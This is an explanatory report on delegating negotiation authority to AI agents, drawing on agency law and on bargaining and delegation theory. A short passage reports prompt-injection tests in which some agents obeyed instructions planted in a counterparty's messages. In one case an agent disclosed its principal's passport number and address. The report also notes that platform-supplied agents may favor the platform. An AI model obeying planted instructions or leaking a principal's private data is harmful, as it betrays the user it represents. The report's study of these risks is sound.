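# How much authority to give an AI agent that negotiates for you

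## Principals, agents and limits: the basic terms

An AI negotiating agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that bargains with another party on behalf of a person or an organization. AI companies are starting to offer consumers agents that shop for them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026), though some retailers, including Amazon, block such agents. An agent that shops at posted prices mostly has to find the right product, but one that bargains must also judge which price to accept and when to walk away. The user must decide how many of those judgments the agent may make alone.

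Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a used bicycle. The bicycle is worth $100 to the user, perhaps because a nearby shop sells a similar one for that. The seller would rather keep it than accept less than $60. At any price between $60 and $100, the user and the seller are both better off than without a sale.

The user is the *principal*, the person or organization for whom the *agent* negotiates, and the seller is the *counterparty*. The seller may bargain in person or send an agent too. These terms come from law. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, an agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and both must consent to the arrangement. The bicycle agent does not strictly qualify, because a comment in the Restatement, quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), treats computer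 programs, "at present", as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt still uses the vocabulary of agency law because the problems of delegating to people and to AI look so similar.

The $100 is the user's *reservation value*, the worst terms the user would still prefer to no deal. The seller's is $60. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, a teaching sheet from MIT, ties the reservation value to the best alternative outside the negotiation, so if the shop cuts its price to $90, the user's reservation value also falls to $90. If the two sides settle at $75, the user's gain, or *surplus*, is $25 and the seller's is $15. The total is $40 whatever the price, because a lower price only moves money from the seller to the user. A negotiation that ends without agreement is an *impasse*, which here would lose the whole $40. If the seller wanted at least $110, though, no price would suit both sides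 and an impasse would be the right result.

Before the agent writes to the seller, the user gives it a *mandate*, which is its full set of instructions and limits. (*When Others are Counting on You*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, uses the word more narrowly, for the degree of negotiating authority the principal grants.) Part of the mandate sets the agent's *authority*, which is what it may agree to on the user's behalf. *Discretion* is the range of choices it may make without asking. If the mandate is "buy this bicycle for $100 or less", the agent has authority to agree to $85. It has discretion over everything the user left open, such as the first offer, how fast to raise it, and whether to hold out another day at $70.

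Every mandate leaves the agent some discretion. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning but isn't told how to send it. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, when UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had the authority to do this, because the legal test is what an agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted, and the urgency made the expensive choice reasonable. The bicycle agent faces the same kind of gap if the seller agrees to $90 and offers to deliver for another $15, because the user never said whether "$100 or less" includes delivery.

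### The limits a principal can set

The user can narrow the agent's discretion in several ways, and can combine them.

| Limit | What the user tells the bicycle agent |
|---|---|
| Price cap (for a seller's agent, a floor) | Never agree to more than $100. |
| Ask-first band | Accept anything up to $80. From $80 to $100, ask me first. |
| Ratification | Get the best terms you can, but no deal binds me until I approve it. |
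| List of negotiable issues | Bargain over price and pickup day, nothing else. |
| Secrecy | Don't reveal my top price, my address or the fact that I have no bicycle at the moment. |
| Deadline | Stop on Thursday evening, deal or no deal. |
| Ban on certain tactics | Don't invent a rival offer. |

A *cap* need not equal the reservation value. The user would pay up to $100 for the bicycle but may still tell the agent to stop at $70. The agent can still reach a deal with a seller who will take $60, but it will walk away from a seller who needs $75, even though the user would gladly have paid that.

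An *ask-first band* softens the cap by requiring the agent to ask the user about terms that fall between those it may accept alone and those it must never accept. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) builds one into a benchmark for AI agents that handle refunds, bills and private sales. In a transcript from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent negotiating how to split $100 was authorized to let the other side have $42. The other side, which had already gone back on tentative agreements at $40 and $41, demanded $43, and the agent asked the user whether to hold or accept. The user told it to offer $42 once more and then to take $43 rather than risk no deal. The user's first limit was therefore not their reservation value, and the agent found that out only by asking.

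*Ratification* goes further, since the user must approve the finished deal whatever its terms. Sellers have reason to be wary of this. The Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Authority Do They Have?* describes a common ploy in which a negotiator reveals at the end of the talks that the deal needs approval from "upstairs", then returns to demand more. The usual advice is to ask about the other side's authority before discussing anything of substance. But an agent without power to bind can also be used honestly. Robert Mnookin and Lawrence Susskind, in a book summarized by the Program on Negotiation, argue that agents are often most effective at the outset if they cannot make binding commitments, because they are then free to invent options.

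Inventing options does little good if the agent may discuss only the price. In Rowe's example of a house sale, the seller does not care about the curtains and the buyer can easily wait a few months to move in. Suppose the bicycle's seller is moving out and having it collected by Friday is worth $10 to them, while the user can fetch it on any day. An agent limited to price cannot gain that $10, but one that may also bargain over the pickup day can offer Friday in return for a lower price, which raises the joint surplus from $40 to $50. This is a *trade across issues*, in which a party gives way on something it cares little about in return for a gain on something that matters more to it.

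Revealing the user's limit can cost them the entire gain from a deal. Liu ran a simple rule-based agent that kept its limit secret, and it captured on average 70 percent of the available surplus. When one added sentence disclosed its principal's reservation value, the same agent captured none. On the bicycle, that would be the difference between paying $72 and paying $100. This is a worst case, because Liu scripted the counterparty to exploit every such disclosure and notes that today's language models often fail to do so. The deadline is also worth keeping secret, since the scripted counterparty concedes less once the agent reveals that time is short.

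Banning certain tactics can cost the user money. For example, inventing a rival offer of $55 might lower the price by $10. But a user who would be ashamed to tell that lie in person, or who expects to meet the seller again, may prefer to pay the extra $10.

### Protection from the agent, pressure on the counterparty

A user might cap the agent at $70 for two quite different reasons.

One reason to limit an agent's authority is distrust. Human agents have interests of their own. The Program on Negotiation points out that a company's buyer who earns most from a quick deal may accept too high a price. Lazear (2015), in *The Impatient Salesperson and the Delegation of Pricing Authority*, finds a similar problem on the selling side. If a sale falls through, the owner still has the goods but the salesperson has nothing, so the salesperson prefers a lower price than the owner does. Owners are therefore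 reluctant to hand over pricing authority, even to salespeople who know the market better. An honest agent can also misunderstand its instructions or give in to a persuasive seller. A *protective* limit contains the damage in all these cases. Even if the bicycle agent is gullible, the user never pays more than the bicycle is worth as long as the agent's $100 cap holds. The seller does not need to know about such a limit, and on Liu's figures it is much better if the seller doesn't.

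Keeping a price cap secret carries a legal risk, however. Lawyers distinguish *actual authority*, the power the principal has given the agent, from *apparent authority*, the power a third party reasonably believes the agent has because of what the principal said or did. A seller who can show apparent authority may be able to hold the user to a price above a cap the seller never saw.

The other reason for a cap is to get the seller to accept a lower price. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described a buyer whose board of directors has authorized a price of $16,000 "but not a cent more" and cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale, even if the property is worth far more to the buyer. A $70 cap on the bicycle agent could likewise get the user a better price. But this *tactical* use of a limit works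 only if the seller knows of the cap and believes it will hold. Otherwise, Schelling wrote, it is "a needless surrender of flexibility". A side makes a *commitment* when it gives up its freedom to concede in a way the other side can see and believe.

A mandate that serves one of these purposes well may serve the other badly. An ask-first band protects the user, but a seller who knows that the agent can check with the user about $75 has little reason to treat $70 as final. Telling the seller "my limit is $100" gives the seller the whole surplus, while "my limit is $70" may save the user money. But any buyer's agent can make either claim, true or not, so the seller has to decide whether to believe it. If the agent holds to $70 and the seller has meanwhile committed to taking no less than $80, they reach an impasse even though both sides wanted to trade the bicycle. Schelling also saw the danger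 that a commitment can fix a position the other side is unable to meet.

### How AI agents differ from human ones

Few people would pay a human representative to haggle over a $100 bicycle, but a program costs so little to copy and run that the job becomes worth delegating. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) notes that AI agents can start up instantly, run without breaks and take part in many market interactions at once. LaMontagne's article for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, describes agents that negotiate with several sellers in parallel. A user could have negotiations under way for thirty bicycles at once. More than one seller might accept, so the mandate needs to limit the number of deals as well as the price. A badly worded instruction will also affect all thirty negotiations.

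An AI agent can ask its principal for approval at any moment. Schelling's directors were out of reach for months, but the bicycle user probably carries a phone. In Liu's benchmark, asking the principal a question only uses up one of the agent's ten turns. With real users, each question also takes some of their attention, and someone who wants to rule on every offer has little need for an agent.

The bicycle agent earns no commission either, so it has no direct equivalent of the salesperson's incentive to close quickly, but it may still be disloyal. LaMontagne reports a distinction between an agent that users bring with them and one that the shopping platform lends them. The platform's agent may favor the platform's interests without the user noticing. The lack of a commission also gives the user one less way to influence the agent. Kolt argues that the usual tools for disciplining human agents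 (pay, monitoring, penalties) may fail on AI agents. Those tools help keep a human agent in line, as does the legal duty of loyalty, which Desai and Riedl explain is supposed to spare the principal from spelling out every wish. A user who cannot count on such pressures has to spell out more in the mandate.

AI agents also misread instructions in ways that a person rarely would. Desai and Riedl cite the example of an AI agent that is told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. The counterparty can also plant instructions, which is known as *prompt injection*. A language model receives both the seller's messages and the user's mandate as text, so it can mistake a line in a message for an order. Liu tested 17 models with freely downloadable weights, and they followed planted instructions in 5 to 57 percent of the episodes that contained one. In one episode,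 the planted text was disguised as an automated compliance check, and the agent replied with its simulated principal's passport number and home address, a disclosure that a price cap can't prevent.

This report is about how much the user should let the agent decide alone. An agent with wide discretion can find trades and close deals that a rigid mandate would block. Tight limits contain its mistakes and may win a concession from the seller, but they risk losing the bicycle. The report starts with theory, covering models of commitment, of delegation, and of programs whose instructions the other side can read. It then turns to evidence on people, first from laboratory experiments with human representatives and then from house sales, court settlements, labor talks and treaties. The evidence on AI agents, which follows, is newer and thinner. It includes simulated bargaining, experiments that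 vary how closely users instruct and supervise their agents, and some trading of real goods. Agency law and payment standards come next, because they determine how much a limit protects the user once the agent has overstepped it.

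## Theory of commitment: why a limit on the agent can win a better price

In the bicycle example, the user and the seller both gain from a sale at any price between $60 and $100, so either would give way a little rather than lose the sale. The seller can truthfully say that paying $85 is better for the user than having no bicycle, and the user can truthfully reply that taking $75 is better for the seller than keeping it. Schelling saw that the two sides' values don't settle such an argument. One side eventually concedes because it thinks the other won't.

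A bargainer who can no longer concede may therefore do better than one who still can. As Schelling put it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls having the idea in graduate school and seeing it confirmed during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. His 1956 essay became the second chapter of his 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*, and most later theory of commitment in bargaining starts from it.

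### How a bargainer can lose the power to concede

Any buyer can claim to have a limit, so Schelling's remedy is to make the claim true. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who signs an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for it. Buying at $16,500 would then cost the buyer $21,500, more than the house is worth to them, so a seller who sees the bet can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

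But the seller can negotiate with the third party. By threatening to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing, the seller can get them to release the buyer from the bet for a modest sum. The bet moves the bargaining to another person, and it helps the buyer only to the extent that this person is hard to reach or has little reason to give way. A cap on an agent has the same weakness, because the seller can bargain with the principal instead.

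Schelling thought an agent could still help in two ways. First, the principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change, and let the other side see that they are. For example, a messenger far from home can't get new orders before the time for a deal runs out. Similarly, American officials who bargain under a statute have a firm position if Congress clearly won't meet in time to amend it. Second, the principal can hand the dispute to someone with different stakes. An insurance company's threat to sue over a dented car is easier to believe than the driver's, because the company has a reputation to keep up for the next accident.

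A commitment will fail, even if the other side sees and believes it, when that side has already made one of its own. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer final. Whoever says them first wins, since the other side can only accept or go without. If the two bargain by letter, though, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then neither can accept the other's offer. A bargainer can even benefit from being unreachable by mail, as long as the other side knows it, because a final offer can't deter someone who never receives it.

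The wording of a limit also affects whether the other side believes it. Schelling doubted that anyone could be firm about an odd figure such as an hourly wage of $2.07½, and thought a round number or a principle was easier to hold to. "Never more than the shop's trade-in price" is easier to believe than "never more than $71.35". Adding issues weakens a limit, because the side that set it can then retreat without appearing to. If the agent may also bargain over a lock, a $70 cap on the bicycle soon becomes $70 for the bicycle and $15 for the lock. The user can prevent this by letting the agent discuss only the bicycle's price, but then the agent can't trade one issue against another.

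A narrow agenda also gives some protection against threats. Schelling's example is a tariff negotiation over cheese and automobiles in which one country threatens to raise an unrelated tariff out of spite. If the other country's negotiators have no instructions about other goods, they can't consider the threat, and the first country has to save it for another occasion. Similarly, a bicycle seller who threatens to post a nasty review unless the price goes up will gain nothing from an agent that has no authority to discuss reviews, unless the seller can write to the user instead.

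### What an $80 cap is worth

Schelling's house buyer knows the seller can accept $16,000. People shopping for a used bicycle rarely know what the seller can accept, and a limit they set too low will block a sale.

Suppose the user thinks the seller's minimum price *s* is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $100. The seller knows that the bicycle is worth $100 to the user, because both have seen what the nearby shop charges. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume also that the two agents follow a fixed rule. The seller's agent states *s* truthfully, the user's agent states a limit *c*, and they trade at the price halfway between the two. If *s* is higher than *c*, there is no deal.

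With a limit of $100, the agent always reaches a deal. The seller's minimum averages $70 and the price averages $85, so the user gains $15 on average. The seller also gains $15 on average, for a joint surplus of $30.

Now let the user give the agent a lower cap, and write *x* = *c* − 40 for the distance between the cap and the lowest possible *s*. The chance that the seller can meet the cap is *x*/60. In the deals that do happen, *s* averages 40 + *x*/2 and the price averages 40 + 0.75*x*, so the user gains 60 − 0.75*x* per deal. Multiplying this by the chance of a deal gives the user's expected gain:

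(60*x* − 0.75*x*²) / 60

The expression is largest at *x* = 40, which means a cap of $80 and an expected gain of $20. Each dollar taken off the cap, starting from $100, lowers the price by 50 cents in every deal that survives but loses one seller in sixty. At first, losing those sellers hardly matters, because the user would have paid them nearly $100 for a bicycle worth $100. By the time the cap is down to $80, each lost deal would have left the user $20 better off, so losing one seller in sixty reduces the expected gain by 33 cents. Saving 50 cents in the two-thirds of deals that survive also adds 33 cents, so lowering the cap further gains nothing.

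The amounts in the table are averages over all sellers, with an impasse counting as zero.

| Cap | Chance of a deal | User's gain | Seller's gain | Joint surplus | User's gain if the seller ignores the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100% | $15.00 | $15.00 | $30.00 | $15.00 |
| $90 | 83% | $18.75 | $10.42 | $29.17 | $13.33 |
| $80 | 67% | $20.00 | $6.67 | $26.67 | $8.33 |
| $70 | 50% | $18.75 | $3.75 | $22.50 | $0 |
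| $60 | 33% | $15.00 | $1.67 | $16.67 | $0 |

The $80 cap gives the user $5 more and the seller $8.33 less. The $3.33 difference is surplus lost because sellers who need between $80 and $100 no longer sell to the user, who would have gained from paying them what they needed.

This all assumes that the seller believes the cap. Suppose the cap binds the agent but the seller ignores it and insists on the old price, halfway between *s* and $100. With an $80 cap, only sellers whose minimum is $60 or less will ask for a price the agent can accept. The chance of a deal drops to one in three and the user's gain to $8.33. The result is the same if the seller has never heard of the cap. So in this example, a secret cap only loses deals if it is below the user's reservation value, and does no harm if it is exactly $100.

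If the seller believes the cap with probability *p*, the $80 cap beats having no cap when 20*p* + 8.33(1 − *p*) is more than 15, which requires *p* above 57 percent. A $90 cap requires only 31 percent and, if believed, gains $3.75 of the possible $5. It is the better of the two unless *p* is at least 80 percent, so the theory supports a milder cap when the seller may not believe the user.

The seller has good reason for doubt, because a successful bluff earns the user even more than a real cap. A user who pretends to have an $80 limit, and drops it whenever a seller can't meet it, would average $21.67 as long as the other sellers believed the limit was real. Once they had seen a few users give way, they would hold out too.

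### When the seller sets a limit too

So far we have assumed that the seller reveals the true minimum. A real seller, or the seller's agent, would ask for more than that, just as the buyer would offer less than the true maximum. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyzes the case where both sides do this. In its game, now called a double auction, each side knows its own reservation value but has only a probability distribution for the other's. The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers. Otherwise they don't trade.

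Suppose the buyer's value for the bicycle is uncertain too, and equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $100. The game then has an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, in which both offers are straight-line functions of the true values. The buyer offers two-thirds of their value plus $18.33, and the seller asks for two-thirds of their minimum plus $28.33. A buyer who values the bicycle at $100 offers $85. A seller who would take $60 asks for $68.33, and the two trade at $76.67. But a seller who needs $90 asks for $88.33, which is more than the buyer's offer, so there is no sale even though the bicycle is worth $10 more to the buyer. That seller asks for less than their true minimum but never sells at a loss, because no buyer offers more than $85. In general, the two sides trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $15.

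If both sides were honest, their joint surplus would average $10, or $5 each. That total is lower than the earlier $30 because many buyers now value the bicycle at less than $100, and half the time the seller values it more than the buyer does. If only the buyer shaded the offer, in the way that made $80 the best cap for a buyer who values the bicycle at $100, the buyer would average $6.67 and the honest seller $2.22. When both shade their offers as in the equilibrium, each averages $4.22. So either side can gain by setting a limit against an honest opponent, but if both do it, both end up worse off than if both were honest.

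The equilibrium still captures $8.44 of the possible $10, or 27/32. It blocks 44 percent of the deals that would have benefited both sides, but those are the deals with the smallest gains.

No cleverer procedure would recover the missing $1.56. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered every possible set of bargaining rules, from sealed offers to haggling for a month. They proved that none can bring about all the worthwhile trades if each side acts in its own interest, may refuse to take part when it expects to lose, and gets no subsidy from outside. For uniform values like these, they also showed that 27/32 is the most that any rules can achieve. (The buyer and the honest seller together had $8.89, but only because that seller told the truth at a cost.)

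The proof relies on making honesty worthwhile for both sides. A buyer with a high value can always imitate one with a low value, so any procedure that depends on the true value has to leave the high-value buyer at least as much gain as imitation would bring. The same applies to sellers with low minimums, who can imitate sellers with high ones. With uniform values, a procedure that completed every worthwhile trade would have to leave the buyer and the seller an average gain of $10 each. Trading the bicycle creates only $10 in total on average, so an outsider would have to put in the other $10.

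Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies only when the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap and have no gaps. It fails in a simple case they give, where the seller's minimum is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3. If the two sides fix the price at $2 and each says only yes or no, every worthwhile trade takes place. But a person buying a used bicycle rarely knows the possible values this precisely. Some impasses are therefore nobody's mistake, since an agent that never missed a worthwhile deal would have to be too generous in its other deals.

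### Limits that may not hold

Nobody in a double auction can change an offer after submitting it. Most real limits on an agent are less binding, because the user can overrule the agent. The user loses some money, time or pride by doing so, and the seller may not know how much.

Vincent Crawford's 1982 model builds on this uncertainty. Each side announces a demand and only afterwards learns, privately, how much it would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible, each side decides whether to stick to its own. Both may have made tough demands in the hope that they would lose a lot by backing down and the other side would lose little. When both would lose a lot, they reach an impasse, though neither has behaved irrationally.

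Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found in 2008 that a small risk that commitments fail can make the problem worse. In their model, both sides may try, at a low cost, to commit themselves before the talks begin. If every attempt succeeds and the seller is sure to commit to taking the whole surplus, the user gains nothing from a rival commitment. The user may as well save the cost, and the sale goes through on the seller's terms. (A clash remains possible if neither knows what the other will do.) But if attempts sometimes fail, the user has a reason to try as well, because a user who has committed successfully takes everything when the seller's attempt fails, and would get nothing in any case when it succeeds. The seller reasons the same way, so both try for the whole surplus.

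If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, both succeed, and the parties reach an impasse, with probability *q*². Suppose the bicycle offers a joint surplus of $40 and each attempt has an 80 percent chance of success. The two sides then fail to trade 64 percent of the time, and their expected joint surplus falls to $14.40. If each attempt had only a 50 percent chance of success, their expected surplus would be $30. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* identifies two assumptions behind this result, that the parties can attempt commitments only before the negotiation and that they can't be certain of success. Two users who fix their agents' caps in advance, each unsure whether the other side's cap will hold, are in much the same position.

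Bargaining is calmer when both sides know the penalty each would face for backing down. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) lets each side partly commit itself to a share of the surplus and then back down, with a penalty that rises with the size of the retreat. Both sides know both penalties in advance, and Muthoo assumes that they settle on a standard compromise, the Nash bargaining solution, which takes those penalties into account. The side whose penalty rises more with each further step back gets the larger share. A limit that is only awkward to overrule can therefore help the bicycle user, as long as the seller can see how awkward it is and would find it easier to back down.

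A greedy demand can strengthen the opponent's resolve. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) presents an infinite-horizon model in which each side's ability to commit depends on what the other has demanded. A seller who needs $60 for a bicycle gains only $1 by accepting a cap of $61. If backing down from the asking price hurts the seller's pride or reputation even slightly, that dollar may not be enough. A cap of $75 is harder to refuse because the seller would give up a $15 gain. In Dutta's model, the bargainers either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible ones and go through a delay before one of them concedes and accepts the penalty for doing so.

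These models give different predictions of how often commitment leads to an impasse, mainly because they differ in who is assumed to know how much a negotiator would lose by backing down. Laboratory experiments can vary that knowledge directly.

### When the agent is the commitment

A principal can also commit by choosing whom to send. Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, modeled two parties who each pick a negotiator, knowing that the negotiators will bargain according to their own preferences. Unless the parties have identical preferences, both send someone whose preferences differ from their own. One party may come out ahead, but often both do worse than if they had represented themselves. The result depends on the assumption that both parties choose at the same time and each considers only its own advantage, as in the double auction.

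The agent may also know things that the principal doesn't. *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021) studies a principal who can delegate the negotiation to a biased agent with private information about what an agreement would cost. Delegation can help the principal in this model, but some equilibria involve wasteful delay before an agreement.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, reached a more hopeful result for cases where both sides can read the contracts between principals and agents. They showed that suitable contracts can make any efficient outcome the only equilibrium of the game. An outcome is efficient if no change would help one side without hurting the other, which for the bicycle means a sale at any price from $60 to $100. If the user pays the agent only for a price of $80 or less, and the seller pays an agent only for $80 or more, both agents settle on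 $80. A seller who raised the threshold to $85 would get no sale, so neither principal has a reason to change the contract. The same reasoning works at $65 or $95, so visible contracts can support a fair bargain or a lopsided one, and the user can't predict which from this result.

Most of this advantage disappears if the seller can't see the agent's contract. The seller can then respond only to the contract that seems likely, so the user can change the real one without affecting the seller's behavior, and will do best with an agent who acts just as the user would. Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that secret contracts therefore can't serve as commitments when everyone knows that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract exists that solves the ordinary problems of getting the agent to work properly.

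Katz added that these conditions will typically not hold. A company that pays its buyer a bonus for every dollar saved, simply to make the buyer work hard, may end up with a tougher negotiator than it would be itself. A seller who knows how such companies usually pay their buyers can expect this toughness without seeing the contract. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, likewise found cases in which delegation helps even though the other side can't observe it. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or outright instructions, on whether the game repeats, and on how likely it is that the delegation comes to light after all. An AI shopping agent that is known to refuse every price above its cap could build that kind of reputation over thousands of sales. (A counterparty that could read the agent's code would see the cap directly, without waiting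 for a reputation to form.)

Even a contract the seller can see doesn't commit the user if the user can freely change it. If the seller refuses to sell within the $70 cap, the agent reports this, and the user, who would rather pay $80 than lose the bicycle, raises the cap. A seller who foresees this will refuse from the start. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2000) examines whether delegation can still create some commitment when the contract can be renegotiated. In the model, the owner of a good sends an intermediary, who may break off talks with the buyer to renegotiate the contract with the owner. The delay this causes preserves part of the commitment. The owner always gains from delegating when the players are patient enough, but the gain is smaller when it is easier to find another trading partner.

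Whether an AI agent meets their central assumption depends on how quickly its user responds. If the user answers within seconds, the cap can change between two messages, so the seller loses nothing by demanding that the agent ask. A user who checks the agent's questions once a day imposes a delay, as does a company whose purchasing committee meets on Mondays, and the company can show the seller its calendar as proof. Taking a hard line gains either side less if both agents can find another trading partner within hours.

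### Ratification as bargaining power

*Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* (Haller and Holden, 1997) studies a group that sends one agent to bargain and then votes on the deal. The group can improve its bargaining position and win more of the surplus by requiring a super-majority, a share of votes well above half, to approve the deal.

Suppose a club of five wants to buy a shared bicycle, and its members would pay at most $100, $95, $90, $80 and $70. If three votes are enough, any price up to $90 will pass. If the rules require four votes, the price can't exceed $80, and a seller who knows this has to lower a higher asking price. But if the seller needs at least $85, the sale fails even though three of the five members would have accepted that price. Haller and Holden acknowledge this risk in their own result, that a minority may reject a deal that would have benefited the group.

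In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo (2024) model two such groups negotiating over a fixed surplus, with treaty ratification in mind. A group's total share rises with its voting threshold and doesn't depend on its size. A higher threshold also makes the division within the group more equal, presumably because the deal has to satisfy more members.

In both models the larger share comes from a voting rule that requires more than a simple majority. A user who shops alone has no such rule. If the seller knows that the bicycle is worth $100 to the user, requiring the user's approval won't make the seller accept less, because the seller expects the user to approve $95. The requirement still protects the user from a foolish agent, but it can lower the price only if approval depends on somebody more demanding. If the user needs a partner's consent, and the partner thinks $80 is plenty for a bicycle,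 the seller faces something close to an $80 cap, and the user may lose the deal if the seller needs $85.

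## Theory of delegation: what the principal loses by restricting the agent

So far we have assumed that the user knows what the bicycle is worth before the agent writes to the seller. Often the agent finds out during the negotiation, when the seller mentions that the gears are new or sends a photo that shows a crack in the frame. An agent with discretion can act on this information at once, but a mandate reflects only what the user knew when writing it. Any limit will therefore sometimes stop the agent from doing what the user would want if they knew what the agent knows.

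### A cap for an agent that likes to spend

Economists call this trade-off the *delegation problem*, which Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977. A principal faces a decision that an agent understands better, but the agent wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent for choosing well and can only say which decisions the agent may take.

Suppose the user needs a bicycle but doesn't know what is for sale nearby. The right amount to spend depends on what the agent finds, and as far as the user knows, it is equally likely to be anything from $50 to $150. The agent will learn the right amount but prefers to spend $20 more, perhaps because its developer earns a percentage of each sale.

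In Holmström's terms, let *θ* be the right decision, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 ($50) to 1 ($150). The agent prefers *θ* + *b*, where its bias *b* is 0.2. If the agent chooses *d*, the user loses (*d* − *θ*)², so a $40 error is four times as bad as a $20 error.

An agent with complete freedom always overspends by *b*, so the user loses *b*², or 0.04. A user who decided alone, knowing nothing, would spend $100 every time and lose 1/12 on average, or about 0.083.

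A cap *c* does better than either. It changes the agent's choice only when the agent wants to spend more than *c*, which happens when *θ* is above *c* − *b*. In all those cases the agent spends exactly *c*, so the user should set *c* at the average of *θ* across them. Since *θ* then lies evenly between *c* − *b* and 1, its average is (1 + *c* − *b*)/2. Setting this equal to *c* gives

*c* = 1 − *b*

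and an expected loss of *b*² − 4*b*³/3. An agent that likes to overspend by $20 should have a cap of $130.

| How much the agent likes to overspend | Best cap | How often the agent gets its way | User's loss with the best cap | User's loss with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $150 | always | 0 | 0 |
| $10 | $140 | 80% | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| $20 | $130 | 60% | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| $30 | $120 | 40% | 0.054 | 0.090 |
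| $40 | $110 | 20% | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| $50 | $100 | never | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The agent's discretion should shrink as its interests move away from the user's. At a bias of $50 or more, the agent has no real discretion, because it always spends up to its $100 cap, which is what the user would have chosen without an agent. At any smaller bias, a capped agent is better than no agent. This is true even at $30, where an uncapped agent would be worse than none. The cap only protects the user from the agent's bias. It can't also win concessions, as Schelling's can, because Holmström's model contains no seller who might concede.

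*Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) shows that when some amounts are likelier than others, the cap is also the best rule for almost all common distributions, provided the bias is small. This fits the way many firms let division managers approve investments up to a certain size. But if small amounts are much likelier than large ones and the bias is big enough, the principal should ignore the agent and decide alone. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives general conditions under which the agent should be free to choose anything within a single range. These conditions hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

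In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2011) find that when only a few situations are possible, the principal should instead leave gaps between the permitted decisions, so that the agent has to compromise. If the agent is slightly more biased, the principal usually does better to shift all the options upward a little than to remove any.

A user who has never bought a bicycle may not know how likely each amount is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule that keeps the worst possible loss as small as possible. If the user must choose one fixed rule, a cap achieves nothing, and the best choice is to give the agent complete freedom if its bias is at most $50 and none if its bias is larger. The user can do better by randomizing part of the rule. The agent may always spend a default amount, may never spend slightly more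 than that, and may sometimes choose from a higher range whose limits the user draws at random. For an agent with a bias of $50, the default is about $91, and amounts between that and $109 are forbidden. Without that gap, the agent would spend a few dollars more than the default even when the bicycles on offer were poor.

### Approving each deal

Instead of working out a cap, the user could insist on approving every purchase. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why this may give the user less control than it seems to. The paper distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In its model, the principal and the agent each put effort into investigating the options. A principal who learns enough picks the best option, but one who learns nothing approves whatever the agent proposes,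 because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. The agent then has real authority without formal authority. A user with thirty approval requests on their phone is in much the same position as the principal who learns nothing.

An agent also investigates less when the user keeps the right to decide, since its work is wasted whenever the user overrules it. Suppose the agent's favorite option gives the user, on average, 80 percent of the best possible gain, and whoever holds the decision takes the other's suggestion after finding nothing. If the user keeps the decision, the user might find the best option 30 percent of the time, and the agent, expecting to be overruled, might find its favorite 50 percent of the time. The user then gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 58 percent of the best possible gain. If the user hands over the decision, the agent might find its favorite 80 percent of the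 time, and the user, now less involved, might find the best option 20 percent of the time. The user then gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that principals should keep the decisions they already understand well and delegate those that matter little to them. They also describe a compromise in which the agent acts without prior approval but the principal can reverse the decision at some cost. The bicycle user has this option when buying from a shop that accepts returns, but usually not when buying from a private seller.

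Approval has another weakness if the user has to rely on the agent's account of the facts. A user who knows that the agent likes to overspend by $20 will respond to a recommendation of $120 by spending $100. The agent can foresee this and recommend $140, which the user will then discount further. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that an agent with this incentive to exaggerate can credibly convey only rough categories. In the example, the agent can convey only whether the right amount is above or below $60, and the user then spends either $105 or $55. The user's expected loss is 0.061, compared with 0.040 if the agent spends freely and 0.029 with the best cap.

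Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that a principal does better by handing over the decision than by asking the agent for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme. So requiring ratification can waste what the agent has learned, even though it can win a better price when the person who must approve the deal is more demanding than the user.

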